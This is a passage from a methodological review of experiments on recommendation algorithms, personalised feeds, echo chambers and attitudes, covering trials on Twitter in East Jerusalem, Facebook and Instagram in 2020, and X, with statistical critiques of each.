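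The researcher then divides each arm by network. With personalisation off, 10% of men with outward networks justify violence, compared with 40% of those with inward networks. In the control arm, where personalisation is on, these figures are reversed. An outward network has neither protected nor radicalised the men, although it appears to protect them when personalisation is off and radicalise them when it's on.

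The error comes from comparing men who ended up with similar networks. In the suppression arm, the men with outward networks are the well-connected ones, while in the control arm they are the poorly connected ones. Random assignment made the two full arms comparable, but dividing them by something that happened later produced groups that are not. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

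A regression would give the same false impression. If T is 1 for suppression and 0 for the control arm, and E is +1 for an outward network and −1 for an inward one, these invented data fit the equation exactly:

Percentage who justify violence = 25 + 0 × T + 15 × E − 30 × T × E

In the published trial, suppressing personalisation had no direct effect on support for suicide bombing (the coefficient was zero), but there was a large interaction, with opposite trends in the two groups.

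Imperfect sorting would also produce a gap. Suppose that only 70% of each set of men build the network shown in the table and the rest build the other kind. Under suppression, 19% of men with outward networks and 31% of men with inward networks would justify violence. In the control arm, the figures would be reversed. Each arm would still have a 12-point gap, even though no one had changed his mind.

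A milder kind of sorting could also create an interaction. Men who accept every suggestion may end up with networks shaped more by Twitter's software than by their own character, while men who refuse every suggestion follow whomever they like. Networks would then be related to the men's existing attitudes in the suppression group, but only weakly in the control group. The resulting trend in only one group would look like an effect of personalisation.

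Checking that both groups had similar networks on average doesn't rule out the problem. In the example, each arm has 50 outward and 50 inward networks, but different men have them.

The published interaction may still be real. The comparison would be roughly sound if suppression had little influence on which men built which networks. But that would be surprising, because the treatment consisted partly of refusing Twitter's suggestions about whom to follow, and it would conflict with the researchers' own theory that personalisation shapes the network.

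Even if the finding is correct, an external tie may have meant something different in each group. Men under suppression chose their external contacts themselves, whereas many of those in the control group's networks probably came from Twitter's recommendations. Two men could both score +0.2 on the E-I index, one because he sought out foreign journalists and the other because he accepted Twitter's suggestions. If their attitudes differed, it would be impossible to tell from the index whether the cause was the algorithm's ordering of posts or the accounts themselves.

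### What a sample of 96 can show

Even with random assignment, the groups in a small trial can differ from the start. Suppose that a quarter of young men would justify suicide bombings and that each group has 48 participants. By chance alone, the groups could easily differ by 9 percentage points before the trial began. Asking the question at the start as well as the end would reveal such a gap, but the published summaries mention only a survey after three months.

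On the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would extend about 17 percentage points either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would be compatible with suppression cutting support from 25% to 8% or raising it to 42%. Finding no direct effect is therefore weak evidence that personalisation is harmless.

Interactions are even harder to estimate because they require dividing the groups again. If half the men in each group had outward networks, there would be 24 men in each of the four combinations, and the interval for the interaction would extend about 35 points either way. Only 24 men in the whole trial would have justified bombings, or about six per combination. Significant results from samples this small tend to exaggerate the true effect, because only a very large estimate can reach significance.

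Testing more network measures also raises the chance of a false positive. GIFCT says the team used a range of them, and Wolfowicz lists density, inwardness, centrality and reciprocity as common choices. Modularity would make five. If a team tested five unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold and none was truly related to the outcome, it would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

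The measures here are related because they all describe the same networks, so the true figure would probably be lower. For the same reason, two significant results aren't independent confirmations. For example, a man whose contacts come from several separate circles is likely to score high on modularity and may well have more external ties too. The abstract doesn't state how many measures the team tested or whether it chose these two in advance.

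### Asking people whether suicide bombings are justified

The survey question names a specific act, which is an advantage over the vague items that Westwood and colleagues criticised. But GIFCT describes one of the questions as asking whether suicide bombings were ever justified. Because of the word "ever", someone who could excuse an attack in one extreme case might answer yes without supporting any attack that has happened. Others might say yes to express anger about the conflict.

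Some participants also had reasons to conceal their views. Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues (2020) point out in *Faces of radicalism* that security services watch radicals on social media. A young man in East Jerusalem might not want to tell researchers from an Israeli university that he approves of suicide bombings, even if they promise confidentiality.

If men in both groups hid their support equally often, the survey would understate support in each group and probably shrink any difference between them. Unequal concealment would be worse because it could create a false difference. Suppose 25% of each group justify bombings, but a fifth of those men hide it in the control group and two fifths hide it in the suppression group. The survey would show 20% support in the control group and 15% in the suppression group, so suppression would seem to have lowered support by 5 points.

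This could happen because the participants knew what they had been told to do. For three months, men in the treatment group had turned down recommendations and kept a separate email address. That might have made them more conscious of being watched, or made them feel safer and more willing to be frank.

Networks can also affect what people are willing to say. A man with many contacts outside his community may have learned that outsiders find support for suicide bombing repellent, and he may understate his support even though his views haven't changed. In the suppression group, this would look the same as an outward network making men less radical, but it wouldn't explain the opposite trend in the control group.

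Even if participants answered honestly, their answers show only their attitudes. The Twitter trial did not measure behavioural radicalisation, and could hardly have done so with only 96 participants.

It also covers only one part of the men's lives. In *Online Radicalisation*, a review of the evidence, Mutton, Lewis and Marsden (2023) found that radicalisation rarely takes place entirely online or entirely offline, and that exposure in both settings may have more influence than exposure in one. The participants presumably still talked to their families and friends, watched television and used other apps, so three months of a different Twitter feed may be a small change, especially for someone who had not used Twitter before.

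### What the researchers concluded

Wolfowicz and colleagues cautiously conclude that the echo chamber effect "may be dependent on the filter bubble", and they call for more research on the structure of online networks. There are several reasons to take the idea seriously. They had a theoretical reason to expect an interaction, so they didn't simply come across it in the data. They also randomly assigned real people rather than automated accounts, and the treatment lasted for months.

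The finding also suggests that two common views, that personalised feeds do little and that they do harm, could both be partly right. A feed might have little effect on a man if it shows him the full variety of his contacts, but do harm if it hides the outsiders he has chosen to follow. The trial can't establish this, but it makes the idea specific enough to test.

Other readings go further than the evidence allows. In *Recommendation Systems and Extremism*, an article based on the GIFCT review, Whittaker (2022) says the interaction demonstrates that communication between peers plays a key role in how algorithmic content affects its audience. To demonstrate that, the researchers would have had to vary the men's contacts independently of their attitudes, but they let the men choose their contacts, as any Twitter user would.

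Wolfowicz is more optimistic about the practical use of the result, concluding that echo chambers can incubate radicalisation but can be burst. The paper's abstract also suggests that personalisation algorithms could help with interventions. For instance, a platform might recommend accounts from outside a user's circle.

The trial gives a reason to be wary of that proposal. Among men in the control group, who kept personalisation on, those with more outward networks tended to show greater support for suicide bombings. If the interaction were causal, recommending outsiders to people with personalised feeds could increase radicalisation. The trend is too uncertain to justify that fear, but anyone who cites the interaction as encouraging should also take this trend into account.

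### The search for a replication

The paper has 35 citations in Scopus, according to the university's record, but no other team seems to have published a replication. Wolfowicz's doctoral thesis, *Disaggregating the Internet-Radicalization Relationship* (2021), which Hasisi and Weisburd supervised, deals with the same combination of personalisation, network structure and social learning. It is part of the same research programme, so it can't serve as independent confirmation.

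Comparable evidence was scarce when the paper appeared. Only three of the 15 studies in the GIFCT review used a control group, and of those three, only this trial asked people about their attitudes to violence. The other two examined which content or accounts the software promoted. In *Terrorism and the internet*, Binder and Kenyon (2022) judged that researchers did not yet solidly understand how echo chambers and filter bubbles affect radicalisation. The four experiments in Wolfowicz and colleagues' systematic review examined exposure to media content, and their average effect was small.

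The megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues also measured an outcome related to violence, but its participants kept their usual feeds, so it can't show whether personalisation and networks interact.

A better test would also assign the networks at random. Researchers could give each new user a starter list of accounts, drawn either mostly from his own community or mostly from outside it, and separately assign him to have personalisation on or off. They would compare the four groups as assigned, even if some users later unfollowed accounts on their list. Differences between the lists would no longer depend on which men prefer which contacts. The trial would have to be much larger. If a quarter of participants justified violence, it would need about 1,150 people in each group to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how much the effect of personalisation differs between the lists.

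If participants already have accounts, researchers could measure their networks before assigning them to a feed. That would avoid the problem in the invented example, because the treatment can't alter an earlier network. It would show whether suppression affects users with outward and inward networks differently, which the trial in East Jerusalem left open. It wouldn't show that the networks cause any difference, since the two groups also differ in other ways.

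## What happened when Facebook and Instagram changed people's feeds?

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run randomised trials on consenting American users. Some of their changes greatly altered what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. In one trial, the researchers also measured support for political violence (cognitive radicalisation) and detected no effect.

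### Three changes to the feed

Guess and colleagues moved one group on each platform to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left a comparison group on the default algorithm. In a companion trial, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*) removed reshares (posts that users pass on from someone else) from people's Facebook feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) kept Facebook's algorithm but ranked posts from like-minded sources lower.

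To show participants less from like-minded sources, Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook program that scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). They treated participants above 0.5 as conservative and the rest as liberal. Friends, Pages and groups counted as conservative if they scored 0.6 or more and as liberal if they scored 0.4 or less. In a conservative participant's feed, the researchers moved everything from conservative sources lower, including non-political posts such as holiday photos. They chose the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people with an almost empty feed.

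This treatment re-ranks each user's feed to make exposure less narrow. It still relies on personalisation, because the software has to predict each user's politics to decide what to demote. That makes it a poor guide to what happens when a platform stops personalising, but a good test of whether narrow exposure hardens attitudes, which is the third link in the causal chain.

Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of users' feeds, and few people accepted. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation for the reshare trial and 193,880 consented, or about one in 75. Participants in the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted their main attitude results to represent Facebook's users as a whole, but weighting can't correct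 for unmeasured traits that lead people to take part.

In the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, 23,377 of the 28,296 eligible people completed at least one survey after the election. Each participant had the same chance of getting the altered feed, and the researchers didn't tell anyone which feed they had.

### What people saw

The table shows the average share of Facebook views that came from each kind of source. Most of the remaining views came from sources with no clear leaning.

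| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Like-minded views for each cross-cutting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| Reshares removed | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |

The chronological feed cut like-minded and cross-cutting views by about a tenth each, so the balance between them stayed the same. Much of Facebook's one-sidedness in 2020 therefore seems to have come from people's choices of friends, Pages and groups, which makes it closer to an echo chamber than a filter bubble. Facebook's earlier suggestions may have influenced those choices, but switching off the ranking couldn't undo them.

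The ordinary feed showed people more like-minded posts than the chronological feed did, which González-Bailón and Lazer, two members of the research team, count as an effect of the algorithm. But the difference was only 5.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If a chronological feed barely widens what people see, the lack of change in their attitudes is weak evidence about filter bubbles.

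The chronological feed changed other things much more. Time spent on Facebook fell by 21%, according to Dean Eckles, a researcher who worked for Facebook until 2017 and had publicly predicted a fall of 8%. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023), he suggests that the decline may have reinforced itself, because people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to return. Some of the lost time went to other apps. Iyer reports that, over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2 extra hours) and 20% more on YouTube (about 6 extra hours).

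On Facebook, the share of political content rose by about 15% and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. People also spent less time on Facebook. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, they saw about 9% less political content in total, but about a third more content from untrustworthy sources. According to the paper's abstract, untrustworthy content also rose on Instagram, although Iyer describes that change as not statistically significant.

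Demoting like-minded sources was a cleaner treatment because it reduced exposure to them by 0.77 standard deviations and had no significant effect on time spent. On a typical day, the average person in the comparison group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. The average person with the altered feed saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. Cross-cutting posts rose by only about 16 a day, from 55 to 71, and posts from sources with no clear leaning rose by about 23. People follow few cross-cutting accounts, so a feed that demotes like-minded posts has few cross-cutting ones to replace them.

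Even this change involved little politics, because only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. If that share also applied to the 51 like-minded posts the average participant lost each day, only three or four were political. Uncivil content made up slightly less of what participants saw (2.81% of views instead of 3.15%), as did content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation (0.55% instead of 0.76%).

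People interacted with like-minded sources less overall, because they saw fewer of their posts, but they were more likely to react to the posts they did see, with the rate of commenting and resharing rising by 0.13 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that changing an algorithm can't fully counteract people's taste for agreeable material. The increase may have a simpler explanation, because the posts that stayed visible despite the demotion were probably those the algorithm rated most relevant to the user. One would then expect a higher rate of reactions even if nobody's taste or behaviour had changed.

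### What happened to attitudes

On both Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues detected no significant effect of the chronological feed on affective polarisation or on issue polarisation, which is division over policy.

Their trial was large, but some experts expected tiny effects. Before seeing the results, Eckles predicted that no survey outcome would move by more than 0.02 standard deviations (s.d.). The standard errors, which measure the typical error due to chance, were at least 0.01 s.d., so a 95% confidence interval would extend at least 0.02 s.d. either side of the estimate. A trial with that precision would often miss effects as small as those he predicted.

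The chronological feed reduced participants' knowledge of the news by 0.035 s.d. (interval −0.061 to −0.008), one of the few effects that Eckles could distinguish from zero. He mainly used unweighted results, which describe the participants themselves. Iyer, summarising the weighted results, reports no significant change. Weighting makes estimates less precise, which may explain the difference.

Nyhan and colleagues had eight main measures of attitudes:

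- affective polarisation
- ideological extremity
- how consistently people's positions on issues matched their ideology
- how consistently their views of social and political groups did so
- how consistently their votes and views of candidates did so
- beliefs about election misconduct and outcomes that suited their party
- views of the electoral system
- respect for election norms

The researchers detected no effect on any of the eight measures. Seven estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, for votes and views of candidates, was 0.056 s.d. and less precise. It pointed towards greater ideological consistency among people who saw less like-minded content, the opposite of what the filter bubble theory predicts. None of the measures covered support for political violence.

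The researchers did report on support for political violence in the reshare trial, and according to Iyer, removing reshares had no statistically distinguishable effect on it. This finding concerns cognitive radicalisation, so it is closer to the original claim about extremism than anything the team found about polarisation. But we can learn little about filter bubbles from this treatment, because it removed one way for posts to spread, left Facebook's personalised ranking in place and didn't change the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources (see table). The trial could also have missed a small effect, since few people support violence.

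Removing reshares probably didn't reduce affective polarisation either. Eckles gives an interval of −0.005 to 0.030 s.d., which includes only very small reductions.

In another trial from the same project, researchers removed political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the election. Most presidential advertisements targeted the party's own supporters, so the trial removed personalised, largely like-minded content. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and reports no detectable effect on polarisation.

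### What an equivalence bound means

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a treatment had no effect. For example, a large trial and a small trial could both estimate that a new feed lowers polarisation by 0.01 s.d., with a standard error of 0.03 s.d. in the large trial and 0.10 s.d. in the small one. Neither result is significant, but the large trial is much more informative because it rules out a wider range of effects.

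An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects of a chosen size or larger. If researchers choose 0.1 s.d., for example, they test whether the data rule out an increase of at least 0.1 s.d., and then do the same for a decrease. If both tests succeed, they conclude that the true effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1 s.d., which are the equivalence bounds.

When each test uses the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits inside the bounds. The large trial's interval fits, running from about −0.06 to 0.04. The small trial's interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.15, so it can't rule out an effect of 0.1 s.d. in either direction.

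Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on eight measures. The bounds are ±0.1 for seven of these, and 0.001 and 0.111 for the eighth, which covers votes and views of candidates. They describe these analyses as exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to them in advance.

Whether 0.12 s.d. is small depends on the comparison. On a scale with the same spread as the one Voelkel and colleagues used for partisan animosity, it would be about 2.5 points out of 100. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarisation in the US has risen by an average of 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.12 s.d. would be nearly six years' rise, which would be a lot for three months of a different feed. The trial rules out an effect that large, but not one equal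 to two or three years' rise.

The bounds also limit how strongly exposure can affect attitudes. The treatment reduced like-minded exposure by 0.77 s.d. If each s.d. of exposure moved affective polarisation by 0.1 s.d., as in the invented example in the first section, the treatment would have moved it by 0.077 s.d., which is inside the bounds. If the relationship were twice as strong, the effect would have been 0.154 s.d., well outside them. The estimates themselves suggest a much weaker relationship, or none.

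### Were some people affected more than others?

An average effect near zero could hide an effect on people whose feeds were unusually one-sided. The median Facebook user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources, but 20.6% of users received more than 75% from such sources. Facebook had about 231 million monthly users in the US, so that is nearly 48 million people.

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether the effects differed by people's ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy, and how much political and like-minded content they had seen before the trial. None of the 272 subgroup estimates for their main measures was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

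Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that people with more one-sided feeds reacted differently. This bears on the East Jerusalem trial by Wolfowicz and colleagues, in which the effect of suppressing personalisation seemed to depend on a man's network. Unlike Wolfowicz and colleagues, Nyhan and colleagues divided people by something measured before the treatment began, and they had over 200 times as many participants. It isn't a replication, because they measured polarisation instead of support for suicide bombings, and they re-ranked an existing feed instead of giving people a new account without personalisation.

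Their trial leaves several possibilities open. The researchers reduced like-minded exposure but, for ethical reasons, didn't try increasing it, so a narrower feed might still harden attitudes. They also classified sources rather than posts, so a moderate article shared by a conservative friend counted as conservative content. And three months may be too short to undo the effects of years on Facebook. Drawing on the trial on X, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) mentions that such effects persist partly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm.

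Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. If the algorithm affected what those friends read and shared, some of its influence would have reached both groups, and comparing them would not have measured that part.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Partway through the trial of the chronological feed, Facebook took emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, which changed the comparison group's feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues count 63 of these "break-glass" changes and object that Guess and colleagues didn't report them.

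Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in Facebook's ordinary feed. The share stayed low from election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021, a period that included the last 51 of the trial's 91 days.

In the original paper, the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may have produced a considerable part of that difference, so the result may not show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

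A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the trial, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. If they had this effect only in the last 51 days, the normal algorithm would have shown about 68, and the gap would be 32%. Under either assumption, the normal algorithm would have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

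This calculation takes the 24% at face value, but that figure is uncertain. It comes from a comparison over time, so something other than the algorithm could have contributed to it. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop. They also looked at links to news outlets that an outside organisation had rated, whereas Guess and colleagues looked at posts from accounts with repeated reports against them. Meta hasn't published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes, so outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty.

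Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta and its research partners also said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The critics object in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes, and argue that this raises questions about the reliability of the data.

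Before the 2024 election, Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, said that the trial, which the journal had published, did not warrant a correction but that readers should know about the concerns. *Science* published a correction to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* on 6 December 2024.

Despite the dispute, the difference between the groups still shows the effect of a chronological feed compared with Facebook's algorithm as it ran at the time, because users were randomly assigned and both groups lived through the same election. But the dispute weakens any claim about the algorithm in ordinary months, especially the claim that it reduces exposure to misinformation.

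If the emergency changes made the algorithm less divisive than usual, leaving it would have done less good, and the trial could also have missed an effect on attitudes that exists at other times. The changes don't seem to have made feeds less one-sided, though. In the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, which ran on the same dates, the comparison group's exposure to like-minded sources stayed at around 53.7%.

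The platforms have also changed, which is a larger obstacle to applying the results now. In 2020, people's feeds consisted mostly of posts from accounts they followed, so a chronological feed mainly changed the order. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021 under pressure from TikTok, which makes it impossible to repeat the trial. González-Bailón and Lazer likewise say that Facebook has added purely algorithm-driven content since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook also made news less visible in those years. Switching personalisation off today would remove much more from people's feeds than it did in 2020, and the effect on attitudes could be larger.

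### What happened when people left Facebook altogether

Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts, which removes the whole platform and not just its ranking. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) did this for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to stay off the platform, then randomly split the 61% who asked for less than $102 into two groups. One group received $102 to deactivate, and the other received nothing and kept using Facebook. More than 90% of the paid group complied.

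In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a larger version with Meta, on Facebook and Instagram separately. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivation. Over the following five weeks, about 15 to 20% of the $150 group used the platform on a given day, compared with nearly 90% of the $25 group.

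The table shows the effects of leaving Facebook, in standard deviations. None of these outcomes concerns political violence.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,670 | 19,857 |
| News knowledge | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Issue polarisation | −0.10 | Not significant; effects beyond ±0.04 ruled out |
| Affective polarisation | −0.06, not significant | −0.03, not significant |

In both years, people who left Facebook knew less about the news, but the results for polarisation were less consistent. In 2018, leaving reduced an overall index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because people's views on policy became less divided. In 2020, issue polarisation didn't change. Allcott and colleagues suggest the results may differ because a presidential campaign exposes people to politics whether or not they use Facebook, and because they asked about different issues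 in the two trials.

The two trials are compatible with the same small effect on affective polarisation. The 2020 estimate for Facebook was a fall of 0.031 s.d., with a 95% interval from −0.062 to just below zero, and the estimate for Instagram was a fall of 0.030 s.d. The Facebook result would have been statistically significant by the usual standard, but the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each platform and had committed in advance to a stricter threshold. Both estimates are for the effect of complete absence on people whom the payment persuaded to leave, so the average difference between the assigned groups (the intention-to-treat effect) was somewhat smaller. A fall of 0.031 s.d. would undo about a year and a half of the national rise in affective polarisation.

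People who leave a platform lose everything on it, including cross-cutting posts, news, family photos and arguments in the comments, so studying them doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. In 2020, leaving Facebook also reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

The results also depend on what people do instead. In 2018, deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also spent 15% less time on news. In 2020, people who left Facebook spent 2 more minutes a day on Instagram and about 8 more on other social apps, such as YouTube and Twitter, which also have personalised feeds.

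Researchers who study people leaving Facebook could misjudge the effect of its personalised ranking in either direction. Suppose that the ranking makes people 2 points more hostile to the other party, while contact with friends of different views makes them 2 points less hostile. People who left would lose both influences, so their hostility wouldn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the ranking is harmless. If instead the ranking had no effect but political arguments in the comments made people 2 points more hostile, leaving would reduce hostility, and the researcher might wrongly blame the ranking.

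## Why did turning X's algorithm on change opinions when turning it off did not?

Gauthier and colleagues found that X users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became slightly more conservative on several political issues, while users who moved the other way didn't become more liberal. The researchers argue that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after turning it off. Parts of this explanation have good support, but the people who turned the algorithm on had previously chosen not to use it, and they may react differently from other users.

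The opinions concerned policy and current events. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation, and the researchers didn't ask about support for political violence.

### Two experiments in one

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that earlier work had only tested turning the algorithm off, for people who might have used it for years. On X, the researchers could test turning it on as well, because some users were already on the chronological feed.

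The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In a first survey in July 2023, 76% said they were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and offered them $2.50 to stay on it and answer a final survey about seven weeks later. To estimate the effect of turning the algorithm on, they compared people who switched from the chronological feed with people who stayed on it. They estimated the effect of turning it off in the same way among people who had started on the algorithmic feed.

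Most participants kept to their assigned feed. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the last one. Gauthier and colleagues report a dropout rate of 21.8%, which is higher than these totals imply, perhaps because they also counted people who were assigned a feed but never finished the first survey.

Dropout was almost identical on the two feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch (22.7%) than among those who didn't (20.9%). In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the media researcher Judith Möller calls people who had to switch "significantly more likely" to leave, but the gap is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers also recalculated their results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout didn't explain the results.

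### How far opinions moved

The table gives raw results for the four groups. The priorities score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for people who prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other two rows are percentages of participants.

| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
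| People in the final survey | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican priorities (score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

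Among people who turned the algorithm off, the same index also moved in a conservative direction, but by only 0.02 s.d., which is indistinguishable from zero.

People who turned the algorithm on were also 5.2 percentage points less likely to reduce their use of X, so some of the change in opinion may come from spending more time on the platform, whatever the feed contained. The estimates held up when the researchers adjusted for how much people used X at the end, but that adjustment is imperfect because the treatment itself affected use.

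The researchers combined affective polarisation and partisanship into a second index. It changed by −0.004 s.d. when people turned the algorithm on and by 0.002 s.d. when they turned it off, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out changes much larger than 0.04 s.d. in either direction. But the index covers only 3,337 people and leaves out 1,628, about a third of the sample. That matches the share of independents, who have no party to feel warm towards. The index therefore probably provides little evidence about hostility among independents, although their opinions seem to have been among those that changed.

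### What the algorithm promoted

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, whichever one they were using. A language model then classified the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
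| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed was more conservative, but it still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, partly because 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

The trial can't show why conservative posts gained more. X may have built the algorithm to favour them, or they may hold people's attention better. In an interview with T-invariant, *Social Networks* (2026), Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, leans slightly towards the attention explanation. She points out that the algorithm also promoted left-wing activists, but participants didn't start following them.

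### From the feed to the accounts people follow

The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed, with their consent. Turning the algorithm on increased how much participants followed conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't detectably change how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Turning it off had no detectable effect on whom they followed, and people who left the algorithmic feed didn't purge their lists.

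To explain why opinions might outlast the algorithm, Gauthier and colleagues needed to separate what the algorithm ranks highly from what people see because they follow someone. If a woman's algorithmic feed is more conservative after seven weeks, the software may be choosing more conservative posts for her, or she may have followed more conservative accounts. The researchers could tell which by looking at her chronological feed, which contains only unranked posts from accounts she follows. The extension had saved that feed even for people assigned to the algorithmic one.

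The 9-point gap (interval 2.6 to 15.5) in posts from conservative accounts comes from comparing the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on with those of people who had never switched. For posts from conservative activists, the gap was 6.1 points. The two groups' chronological feeds showed no such differences before the trial, so the new follows must have caused them.

The gap is surprisingly large, given that the algorithmic feed was only 2.9 points more conservative than the chronological one within a typical user's account. Chance may have inflated the estimate. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the comparison rests on about 150 people. Prolific accounts could also contribute to the gap, since they take up the most space in a chronological feed.

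None of this shows that the new follows changed anyone's opinions. Posts from strangers in the algorithmic feed could have persuaded people, who then followed conservative activists because they now agreed with them. To test the role of follows, researchers would have to vary them separately from the feed, for instance by giving everyone the algorithmic feed and hiding the "follow" button from half.

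When people turned the algorithm off, their feeds regained a lot of news, with posts from liberal outlets rising by 0.50 s.d. and posts from conservative outlets by 0.28 s.d. The share of conservative content didn't detectably change, and neither did their opinions. If the algorithm had moved people right mainly by reducing the news they saw, one might expect restoring that news to move them back at least a little. This fits the idea that the accounts people followed matter more, although the results would look the same over seven weeks if losing news had a lasting effect.

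### Is the asymmetry real?

Finding a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another isn't evidence that the two effects differ. For example, if one estimate is 0.12 s.d. and another is 0.08, each with a standard error of 0.05, only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

If the algorithm's effect were perfectly reversible, turning it off would move people as far left as turning it on moves them right, and the two effects would add up to zero. The methods section of the paper describes a test of exactly this, with results in the supplement. The main results allow a rough version:

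- Turning the algorithm on: +0.124 s.d., with a standard error of about 0.043
- Turning it off: +0.017 s.d., with a standard error of about 0.023
- Sum: 0.141 s.d., with a standard error of √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval for the sum of the two effects runs from about 0.05 to 0.24, which excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry in the overall index. Group size doesn't explain it either, since the comparison with no detectable effect had three times as many people. The asymmetry is less clear for single questions. On the investigations into Trump, the two effects are +5.5 and −1.0 percentage points, and the interval for their sum includes zero, running from about −1 to 10.

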